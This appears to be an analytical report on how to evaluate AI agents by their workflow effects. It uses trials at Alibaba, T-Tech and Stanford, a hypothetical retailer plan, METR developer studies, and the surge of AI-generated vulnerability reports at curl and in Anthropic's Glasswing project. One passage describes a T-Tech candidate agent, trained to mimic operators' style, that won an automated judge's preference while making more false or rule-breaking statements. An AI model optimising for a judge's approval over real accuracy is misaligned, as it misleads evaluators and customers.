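For eligible chats, the agent seems more likely to have slightly increased repeat contact than to have had no effect. Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that it had little effect, but when they analysed the data by the hour instead of by the day, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points.

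### Which failures people could rescue

Workers took over from the agent in 65% of its chats. Two algorithms monitored each chat, one for requests beyond the agent's abilities and one for signs of frustration, and workers could also step in on their own judgement. To see how each kind of chat turned out, the researchers matched 11,069 of the agent's chats with eligible control-group chats that started similarly.

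| How the agent's chat went | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |
| Algorithm detected a technical problem | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Worker chose to take over | 12% | 10% longer | 3.2 points lower, could be chance | 0.52 lower |
| Algorithm detected frustration | 9% | 50% longer | 6.0 points higher | 0.93 lower |

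Workers made up for the agent's limits after a technical failure, though the chat took longer. Chats took 50% longer after an emotional failure and still ended worse.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than the randomised ones. The researchers sorted the agent's chats by how they went, but could match the control chats only on how they began. Some control customers also became frustrated, but the researchers couldn't identify which of them to compare with the agent's frustrated customers. The last row therefore compares people who got annoyed with people who mostly didn't, which exaggerates the harm. The first row understates the harm, because the chats that the agent finished alone were the ones that went smoothly. Even those customers gave much lower ratings. Wang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the agent's style of communication, because these customers didn't come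 back more often.

The paper suggests that workers made less effort with frustrated customers because the chats seemed beyond repair. After taking over, workers sent these customers 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical failure. They took the initiative in 44% of chats with frustrated customers and about 57% of chats after a technical failure, based on a language model's grading of the transcripts. They showed about as much empathy in both kinds of chat.

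One message fewer seems too small a difference to explain a drop of almost a full rating point. The timing of the takeover probably matters more. Workers contributed 43% of the exchanges in the emotional escalations and 65% in the technical ones, which implies that frustrated customers had roughly seven exchanges with the agent before a worker took over, compared with three for customers with technical problems. Customers rate the whole chat, so their ratings may stay low even when the worker handles the rest of it well.

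When workers stepped in on their own judgement, they did so after roughly four exchanges, and ratings fell less. This fits the idea that early intervention helps, but workers may also have picked chats they knew they could fix. Alibaba could test the idea by randomly varying the level of frustration that triggers an alert.

Pay may also have played a part. Alibaba multiplied workers' pay for other chats by a quality bonus, but seems to have paid for eligible chats by number alone. If so, a worker who hurried an angry customer through an eligible chat lost no pay. Pay can't explain why technical escalations went better, because workers were paid the same way for those.

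### The gain in chats the agent never touched

Workers with the agent also did slightly better in the chats they handled themselves. They switched away from each one less often and spent about six seconds less on other chats while it was open. Wang, Zhu and colleagues think the agent freed some of the workers' attention. The pay scheme gave workers a reason to use it on the chats that counted towards their bonus, so a company that pays differently might not see the same gain.

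An evaluator who scored only the agent's own chats would have missed this gain. If both kinds of chat normally last equally long, about two thirds of the total time saved came from chats the agent never handled. Ratings rose by 0.09 across 94% of chats and fell by 0.41 across the other 6%, which is a net improvement, although it could be due to chance. Scoring only the 35% of the agent's chats that it finished alone would have shown chats half as long and no extra repeat contact, but would have left out every case where people had to step in.

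Chat duration doesn't measure staff time, though, and the paper doesn't report how long workers spent supervising the agent. Workers were active for about four minutes in an average chat. In an example calculated for this report, a worker spends four minutes on each eligible chat without the agent, and four minutes on each chat taken over from it. With 65% of chats escalated, takeovers use 2.6 minutes of staff time per eligible chat on average, and the extra repeat contacts add 0.1 minutes. The agent then saves staff time only if supervising it takes less than 1.3 minutes per chat.

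The ratings come from the 17% of customers who gave one. This share was similar in both groups, but frustrated customers seem to have been more likely to respond. In the matched data, customers rated 23% of chats in the emotional comparison and 15–17% in the others. The trial's 17 days were also too short to show whether supervisors would get better at stepping in or stop paying attention. Alibaba gave the agent to everyone the next day, which left no control group for measuring later changes.

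The agent is more than two years old, and a current one would probably need a person to step in less often, so the 65% figure is a poor guide to today's agents. The finding about late takeovers may remain true for longer because it depends more on customers than on the model.

In a separate Alibaba experiment, AI assisted the workers instead of talking to customers. According to *Generative AI in Action* (2026), service became faster and ratings rose, but repeat contact didn't fall. Ratings moved in opposite directions in the two experiments without a clear change in how often customers contacted support again, so ratings can't be used to measure whether problems were solved.

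### An agent that replaced an older bot

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment that measured operators' time directly. The company T-Tech built an agent to answer questions about a referral programme. For eight days, it randomly assigned customers to either the agent or an older scripted bot, both of which could hand a conversation to a human operator.

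| | Older bot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without an operator | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Repeat contact within 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Satisfaction, average score | 4.45 | 4.38 (difference could be chance) |

Operator time per customer fell by 30%. The experiment can't show how the agent compares with people, since the control group had a bot too. The gap in repeat contact shrank from 5.2 points after two days to 2.9 after five, so the agent may have delayed some repeat contacts rather than preventing them.

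The conversations that still reached an operator also got harder. The share reaching an operator fell by 48%, but operator time per conversation, averaged over all conversations, fell by only 34%. Those that reached an operator therefore took about 26% more operator time on average. A manager who cut staff in proportion to the fall in escalations would cut too many, as in the earlier call centre calculation.

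Before this trial, T-Tech had compared several candidate agents on 19,118 customers. One candidate had been rewarded in training for answering in the style of human operators. In a test on stored conversations, an automated judge preferred its answers to those of the eventual winner in 74% of the comparisons that weren't ties. With live customers, it cut operator time by 11%, while the winner cut it by 29%. The winner had done better on another output score, with 8.6% of its answers breaking a rule or containing a false or unsupported statement, compared with 23.5% of this candidate's. Output scores can still be useful for choosing an agent, but T-Tech had to test the agents with live customers to find out which score to trust.

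### Stanford's surgical triage agent

Stanford has accuracy figures for its surgical triage agent but no workflow outcomes yet. *Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool* (Wang, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hospital identifies surgical patients with complex medical problems, so that a hospitalist (a doctor who specialises in inpatient care) can look after them alongside the surgeon. The day before surgery, the software gathers a patient's notes, has a language model compare them with set criteria and writes a recommendation into the record. A hospitalist makes the decision. The software follows fixed steps, so it is much less independent than Alibaba's agent.

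The software triaged 6,193 cases between September 2025 and February 2026. Measured against the hospitalists' decisions, its sensitivity was 94% and its specificity 74%. But hospitalists recorded a decision for only 1,077 cases (17%), covering 31% of flagged cases and 13% of unflagged ones. Patients the software missed are among the unflagged cases, which were less likely to have a decision, so the 94% is probably too high. If the cases with a decision are typical of others with the same recommendation, sensitivity is about 86% and specificity about 87% (calculated for this report).

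The hospitalists' decisions are also an imperfect reference, partly because the hospitalists could see the recommendation before deciding. In a test on 232 earlier cases, hospitalists had picked out only 55% of the patients whom a review panel judged eligible, while the model that Stanford chose found 91%.

That improvement could create a staffing problem. If hospitalists went from taking on 55% of eligible patients to 91%, they would have about 65% more of these patients to look after. To judge the agent by its effect on the workflow, Stanford would need to know:

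- how many eligible patients receive the extra care, and how soon
- whether complications and length of stay fall
- how much time hospitalists save on screening, and how much they spend on additional patients
- whether other patients wait longer for a hospitalist
- what happens to the total cost of care.

Wang, Keyes and colleagues list several of these as future work and suggest comparing patients before and after the tool's introduction. A stronger design would show the recommendations only in randomly chosen weeks and have hospitalists screen by hand in the others, as they did before.

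### An evaluation plan for a service agent

Suppose an online retailer wants to test an agent that handles refunds and delivery problems. The retailer has 200 support workers and receives 8,000 chats a day, 800 of which the agent could handle. The figures in this plan are calculated for this report.

The trial's primary outcomes are repeat contact about the same problem within 14 days and staff minutes per case, including time spent on supervision, takeovers and repeat contacts. The retailer will keep the agent if it saves staff time and the confidence interval rules out a rise in repeat contact of two percentage points or more. Because the agent must pass both tests, having two doesn't make a false success more likely. The two-point limit is there to protect customers, since two extra four-minute contacts per 100 cases would take staff only eight minutes.

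The retailer also tracks ratings, complaints, waiting times and customers who leave before reaching a person. It reports every outcome separately for chats the agent doesn't handle.

T-Tech randomised customers, which keeps a returning customer in the same group. But if the same workers serve both groups, any effect on their attention occurs in both, so the comparison can't detect it. Alibaba randomised workers, which makes that effect detectable, but a returning customer may then reach a worker from the other group. The retailer can avoid both problems by randomising customers and workers, then sending each customer only to workers in the same group. This creates two support centres with separate queues, so the trial can also measure waiting times.

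Splitting the queue takes extra staff, as in the earlier call centre example. A retailer that can't afford them could randomise only the workers and not measure waits. One that can only introduce the agent one team at a time could run a stepped-wedge trial.

The trial should have as many supervisors per agent chat as the retailer plans to have after the launch. Boutilier and colleagues warn that the result of such a trial holds only for the level of service that staff provided during it.

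**Length.** If 43% of customers normally contact the retailer again, as at Alibaba, ruling out a rise of two percentage points takes about 9,600 eligible cases in each group. Allowing for small differences between workers (an intracluster correlation of 0.002) raises this to about 12,000, which takes 30 days to collect. The retailer plans to run the test for eight weeks and report the first two separately, because staff will still be learning how to supervise. It then waits another two weeks to count the last repeat contacts.

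**Logs.** For each case, the system records:

- a case number that links later contacts to the first one
- the version of the agent that handled it
- when the customer asked for a person, when the agent escalated and when a worker replied
- what triggered the escalation: a technical problem, frustration, the worker or the customer
- the worker's active time, including time spent watching the agent
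- what changed in the customer's account, such as a completed refund.

The time to reach a person will also matter legally in California. From January 2027, businesses there must try to connect chatbot customers to a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

The log should count actual transfers to a person, not messages that mention one. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a live test in which a new assistant offered to connect users to a person in 2.5% of its replies, down from 9.6%. The share of actual transfers hardly changed, from 8.6% to 8.2%.

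A log of transfers doesn't show whether the worker understood the case. Several commercial systems pass on the chat history or a summary, but *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) found no evidence in their documentation that they check whether the worker has understood it. In a small random sample of takeovers, the retailer could ask workers to write one line on what the customer needs before they reply, then compare that line with the transcript.

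If supervision takes up most of the time saved, the retailer can look for steps that don't need it. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) propose randomly reviewing some of an agent's actions before it carries them out and comparing the final results. They tested this on benchmarks, with a stronger AI model as the reviewer. For one shopping agent, reviewing its look-ups made almost no difference on average, but reviewing look-ups of account details helped. Testing many kinds of action will produce some misleading results by chance, so the retailer should confirm any promising result in a new trial. It should keep reviewing all large refunds throughout.

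**Model updates.** The retailer freezes the model, its instructions, its tools and the escalation thresholds before the trial starts. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, did this for a sales agent a week before a five-month trial. He works for the vendor, so his results need independent confirmation, but the design is sound. The trial also included two months of measurement without an agent, to check that random assignment and data collection worked.

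If the supplier forces a change, the retailer treats a substantially different version as a new system, as *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026) advises, and compares it only with control cases from the same weeks. If the change comes halfway through the trial, each version has half the data, and its confidence interval is about 40% wider than one for the whole trial.

*Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) favors trials in which the system keeps changing under continuous monitoring. This design suits a company that updates its agent every week. Such a trial evaluates the company's way of updating the agent, so a good result doesn't guarantee that the next version will be good.

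*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends limited rollouts with stopping criteria set in advance. T-Tech accepted critical errors in up to 5% of the conversations it reviewed, and found them in 0.7%. The limit looks loose, since at the trial's volume 5% would have meant about 110 conversations with critical errors a day.

The retailer sets its limit for critical errors at 2% of cases. Each week, experts review 200 randomly chosen agent cases, and the retailer pauses the agent if they find ten or more critical errors. If the true rate is 2%, the chance of a false alarm is under 1% in any week and about 6% over eight weeks. If the true rate is 6%, the chance of a pause in the first week is 77%. The retailer also pauses the agent after a single error that causes serious harm, such as paying refunds into the wrong accounts.

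The retailer doesn't end the trial early, even if the results look good. If an agent has no effect, testing it ten times during a trial and stopping at the first result that is significant at the 5% level gives about a 19% chance of wrongly declaring an effect.

After the launch, the retailer withholds the agent from 5% of customers for several more months. T-Tech's average satisfaction score fell from 4.38 during the trial to about 4.1 in the weeks after its launch, and reviewers found errors in 12% of consultations, up from 9%. The agent may have got worse, the customers may have changed, or the reviewers may have become stricter. A small control group, with the same reviewers checking both groups, would help the retailer tell such explanations apart.

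## AI agents that add work to other people's queues

The retailer in the last example can see the extra work its agent creates, because its own workers take over the cases. Other agents create work for people outside the team that runs them. A developer's agent can write a code change in minutes, but a colleague still has to review it before it goes into the product. A security researcher can have a model search a program for flaws overnight, and the program's maintainers then have to check each one. Because code changes and findings take less effort to produce, more of them arrive for review, but the reviewers' capacity hasn't changed. If the reviewers are on another team, the longer queue doesn't appear in the first team's figures.

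Bartolucci and Vivo imagine a software company that adopts a coding assistant. The company's first quarterly report shows more code and completed tickets, but a report six months later shows longer review queues, more bug fixes and more incidents. They also cite research in real organisations that found AI sped up individuals' early work but added work to the later stages, and that people overstated their own gains.

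### What to count at the receiving step

An evaluator needs four measures from the people who receive the work:

- arrivals per week
- the acceptance rate, or the share of arrivals that the receiving team ends up using
- reviewer hours, including those spent on work the team rejects
- backlog age, or how long the cases that are still open have waited.

The overall measure is finished work divided by the time of everyone involved, including reviewers. In an example calculated for this report, the reviewers have 30 hours a week. They spend an hour reviewing each draft written by a person and accept 90% of those drafts, but spend an hour and a quarter on each agent's draft and accept 75%.

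| Per week | Before the agent | With the agent | With the agent, 24 drafts at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 20 | 50 | 24 |
| Developer hours | 100 | 75 | 36 |
| Reviewer hours | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Changes released | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Drafts added to the backlog | 0 | 26 | 0 |
| Drafts per 100 developer hours | 20 | 67 | 67 |
| Changes released per 100 human hours | 15 | 17 | 27 |

The developers' output per hour more than triples, but customers get the same 18 changes a week. Finished work per human hour rises by 14%. It would rise by 82% if the developers stopped at 24 drafts, since nobody has time to review the other 26. The developers could also spend some of the saved hours reviewing, if they know the code well enough.

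A change should count as finished when users have it. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses security fixes that are in a project's main code but missing from a released version. A count of merged fixes would include these, even though people who run that version are still exposed.

### What the developer trials timed

The best-known trials of AI coding tools come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, in which researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and over 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

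| Trial | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 developers from the first trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The first row is out of date, because the tools are well over a year old. The later rows probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, and 30–50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, estimated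 a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If most of the missing tasks were of that kind, including them would have raised the average.

Agents also make the time per task hard to record. Suppose a developer starts three agents on separate tasks and spends two hours moving between them. If she enters two hours for each task, the trial data will show six hours of work instead of two. Dividing the work she finished in a week by the hours she worked that week avoids the problem.

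Even a perfect record of task time would cover only the developer's time. The trials don't show how long other people spent reviewing the changes or whether users got them sooner. Some of METR's participants said AI changed the quality of the finished code or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, all of which affects the reviewer's work.

The same applies to many of the studies with more favourable results. Bartolucci and Vivo cite a review of several occupations that found productivity gains of 20–60% in randomised trials and 15–30% in field experiments. Such studies typically measure tasks per hour or average handling time. The same gain can help customers at one company but not at another, depending on how much spare capacity the later steps have. The studies also differ in the age of the tools, the tasks and the people involved.

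METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and randomising developers instead of tasks. It expects randomising developers to reduce selection bias in tasks but increase it in developers, and to give less statistical power. None of the three would by itself measure delivery, the number of changes that reach users. To measure it, a company could randomise whole teams together with their reviewers, because developers who share reviewers also share a queue. If nobody will work without AI any more, the company can still randomise how many unreviewed drafts each team may have open and compare delivery between teams.

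### False reports at curl

Security reports show the receiving side in more detail, largely because one maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, has written about it for years. He founded curl, a free program and library for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions. In September 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) described outsiders sending three to four reports a week of suspected vulnerabilities, which are bugs that an attacker could exploit. A security team of seven assessed the reports. Each assessment took from hours to several days and usually involved several people.

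Most of that effort produced nothing. Stenberg recalls in *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) and related posts that more than 15% of reports used to describe real vulnerabilities, but under 5% did in 2025. Many of the reports came from people who had pasted in vulnerabilities that an AI model made up. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, curl first asked reporters to say whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Bans failed because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only somewhat.

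At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports, and submissions fell substantially. But curl had also moved its reports from HackerOne, a platform for reward programmes, to GitHub, so the fall can't be attributed to the end of rewards alone. Rewards also don't fully explain the earlier surge, because Ruby, Node and Rails paid for reports too, and their volumes stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose.

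In March, curl went back to HackerOne without the rewards. The number of reports rose again, but the reports were now good. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of another of Stenberg's posts, puts the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at about 15–16%. When someone asked on social media what curl had changed, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". A before-and-after evaluation might instead have concluded that ending the rewards had driven out the bad reporters.

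In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *"ignore the slop"* that invented reports had practically disappeared since spring. The hundreds of reports from the previous few months had all involved AI in some way, and they were typically accurate.

### Correct reports that arrive too fast

Better reports made the overload worse, because the team's work on a false report ends once somebody disproves it. When a vulnerability is real, the team also has to write a patch, work out when the bug entered the code, draft a public advisory and keep in touch with the reporter.

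In an example calculated for this report, a team spends three hours on each false report it receives and 20 on each real one. With 3.5 reports a week, 5% of them real, that takes about 13 hours a week. If the number of reports doubles to seven a week and 15% are real, the work nearly triples to 39 hours. Someone looking only at the acceptance rate would think things had improved.

curl's actual volume reached more than one report a day in the spring of 2026, and Stenberg was spending almost all his time on them. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, reported that the number of confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting the next release had risen from 13 to 18 in a week. One outside engineer had just spent a week on curl's code, presumably with OpenAI's models, and left the team 22 issues to examine. In October, about ten reports a day arrived for several days, according to Stenberg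 (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

The clearest figures come from curl, which had joined a free scanning service from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once on 5 November. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers classed five as vulnerabilities, 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs, and found that the fix suggested in the remaining report would have created the flaw it warned about. The acceptance rate is 11% if only vulnerabilities count, and 91% if any real problem does. Anthropic could reasonably call the scanner accurate, but the maintainers still had 41 problems to deal with. Thirteen days after the delivery, 11 of those were still open, and nobody had analysed another 23 bugs that Anthropic had sent as ordinary ones.

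The 11% isn't fully comparable with earlier rates, because curl had become stricter about what it called a vulnerability. An overloaded team has good reason to do this, so load can lower the acceptance rate even if the reports stay the same. Evaluators can correct for this by having maintainers regrade a sample of old reports under the current standard.

A count of fixes is also a poor measure of their value. Stenberg points out that AI tends to find problems no user has run into, some in combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. But ignoring everything from AI would be dangerous, since Anthropic had recently found a high-severity flaw in curl, where such flaws are rare.

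### Backlogs of fixes and patches

curl is unusually well organised, and the same imbalance appears across open-source software. In April 2026, Anthropic began giving selected organisations its Mythos model to search for flaws. A month later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities and said that checking, disclosing and patching them now limited progress, where finding them used to.

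Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws disclosed to them, taking two weeks on average, and that some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The two-week average is too optimistic as a forecast because it covers only the 14% of flaws already patched. After about a month of disclosures, no fix that needed three months could be among them. The evaluator should therefore record how long open cases have been waiting as well as how long closed ones took.

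The choice of denominator matters even more. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings in September, of which maintainers had fixed 202, or 0.8%. But Anthropic had reported only about 2,100 of the unfixed findings to maintainers. Counting only the flaws that maintainers had fixed or still had open, the fix rate was about 9%. Hiring more maintainers would not have gotten the unreported findings fixed.

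VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the total had reached 37,966 by November, with nearly 12,000 new findings and 15 new fixes since September. VulnCheck, where Garrity works, sells information about vulnerabilities. New findings outnumber new fixes by so much that the backlog is probably growing. However, the recorded fixes may lag behind the real ones, since Anthropic did not update its public ledger from May until around the start of September. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, adds that the ledger omits whatever Anthropic's partners find and quietly fix in their own products.

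Each released patch then joins another queue at every organisation that uses the software. Microsoft fixed over 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). One security executive quoted in the article says emergency patches often go into core systems within hours, without full testing.

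Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA) also had outages that month. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on patches for flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites worldwide. AI had helped to find those flaws. The evidence linking AI to the other outages is much weaker. Microsoft traced its outage to a defect in a network fix that it had begun to install in the summer. It didn't say what the fix was for, and it ruled out AI agents as the cause. The government saw no sign that the outages were connected.

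An organisation could test the explanation on its own records by comparing how often emergency and routine patches cause a failure. If the rates are the same, haste isn't the problem, although more patches would still bring more failures. It should also track how long it leaves dangerous flaws unpatched, because a team can avoid failed patches by installing none. The order of patching matters too, because attackers are known to have used 1,363 (1.4%) of the roughly 100,000 vulnerabilities that researchers and companies disclosed in 2026. The true number is presumably higher, but a team that patches in order of arrival will spend most of its time on flaws that nobody is exploiting.

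### Remedies and how to test them

In October, curl limited each contributor to two open proposals for code changes, whether or not they used AI. Someone who has two open must finish one before sending another. The limit doesn't cap the total, since 200 contributors could still have 400 proposals open. A shorter queue wouldn't prove that the limit works, because contributors may be keeping other changes on their own computers. A better test is whether curl releases more accepted changes per reviewer hour, and whether good contributors give up.

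**Automated checking.** Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. That would spare maintainers a lot of reading, provided the checks didn't discard serious flaws. To find out whether they did, experts have to examine a large random sample of the discarded findings. If 1% of 3,000 discarded findings were serious, 30 would be lost, and a sample of 100 would have a 37% chance of containing none of them (calculated for this report). Checking also does little for a project that already gets accurate reports but lacks the people to fix the flaws.

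*Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that curl has handled reports of low and medium severity in public since 26 October. Stenberg doesn't expect each report to take less work, but he hopes that more people will share the work. However, attackers can read about a flaw before the fix is released.

The early signs are fairly good. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*, writes that volunteers are submitting fixes for reported bugs, often with help from AI, and that curl had merged code from over 200 people in 2026, more than in any earlier year. He also spends more of his time reviewing their changes, so the policy saves him time only if reviewing a newcomer's fix is quicker than writing one.

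New reports fell to eight that week, but this is little evidence of the policy's effect because curl introduced it during an exceptional surge. The public records make a longer evaluation possible. Every report carries a tag for its stage, as Stenberg (2026) describes in *Scrutinize our assessments*, so anyone can count arrivals and verdicts and measure how long cases have been open. The only missing data are the hours reviewers spent.

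In a May 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), Stenberg wrote that curl would charge senders of AI reports for the time they waste if it could. By January 2026 he had decided against a fee, because international payments and refunds create more work and a fee would keep out some people with real findings.

A refundable deposit would reduce the last problem. If curl charged a $50 deposit and returned it for any real bug, a sender who was wrong nine times in ten would lose an average of $45 a report, while one who was wrong once in ten would lose $5. To evaluate the deposit, curl would have to check whether real reports fell along with false ones. But a deposit wouldn't help with correct reports that arrive too fast, because their senders would get the money back.

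For those, the sender would have to pay for the work or do part of it. Inside a company, managers can charge reviewers' hours to the budget of the team that runs the agent, so that the team has a reason to send fewer and better drafts. A company that scans other people's software can fund a maintainer, as Stenberg has asked curl's commercial users to do, or supply a tested fix with each report. Several of Anthropic's 45 reports came with a patch. A few patches were almost exactly right, but more often the maintainers had to work through a long report and write the fix themselves. The share of supplied patches that maintainers merge with little change, and the hours they spend on the rest, would show how much of the work the sender had taken on.
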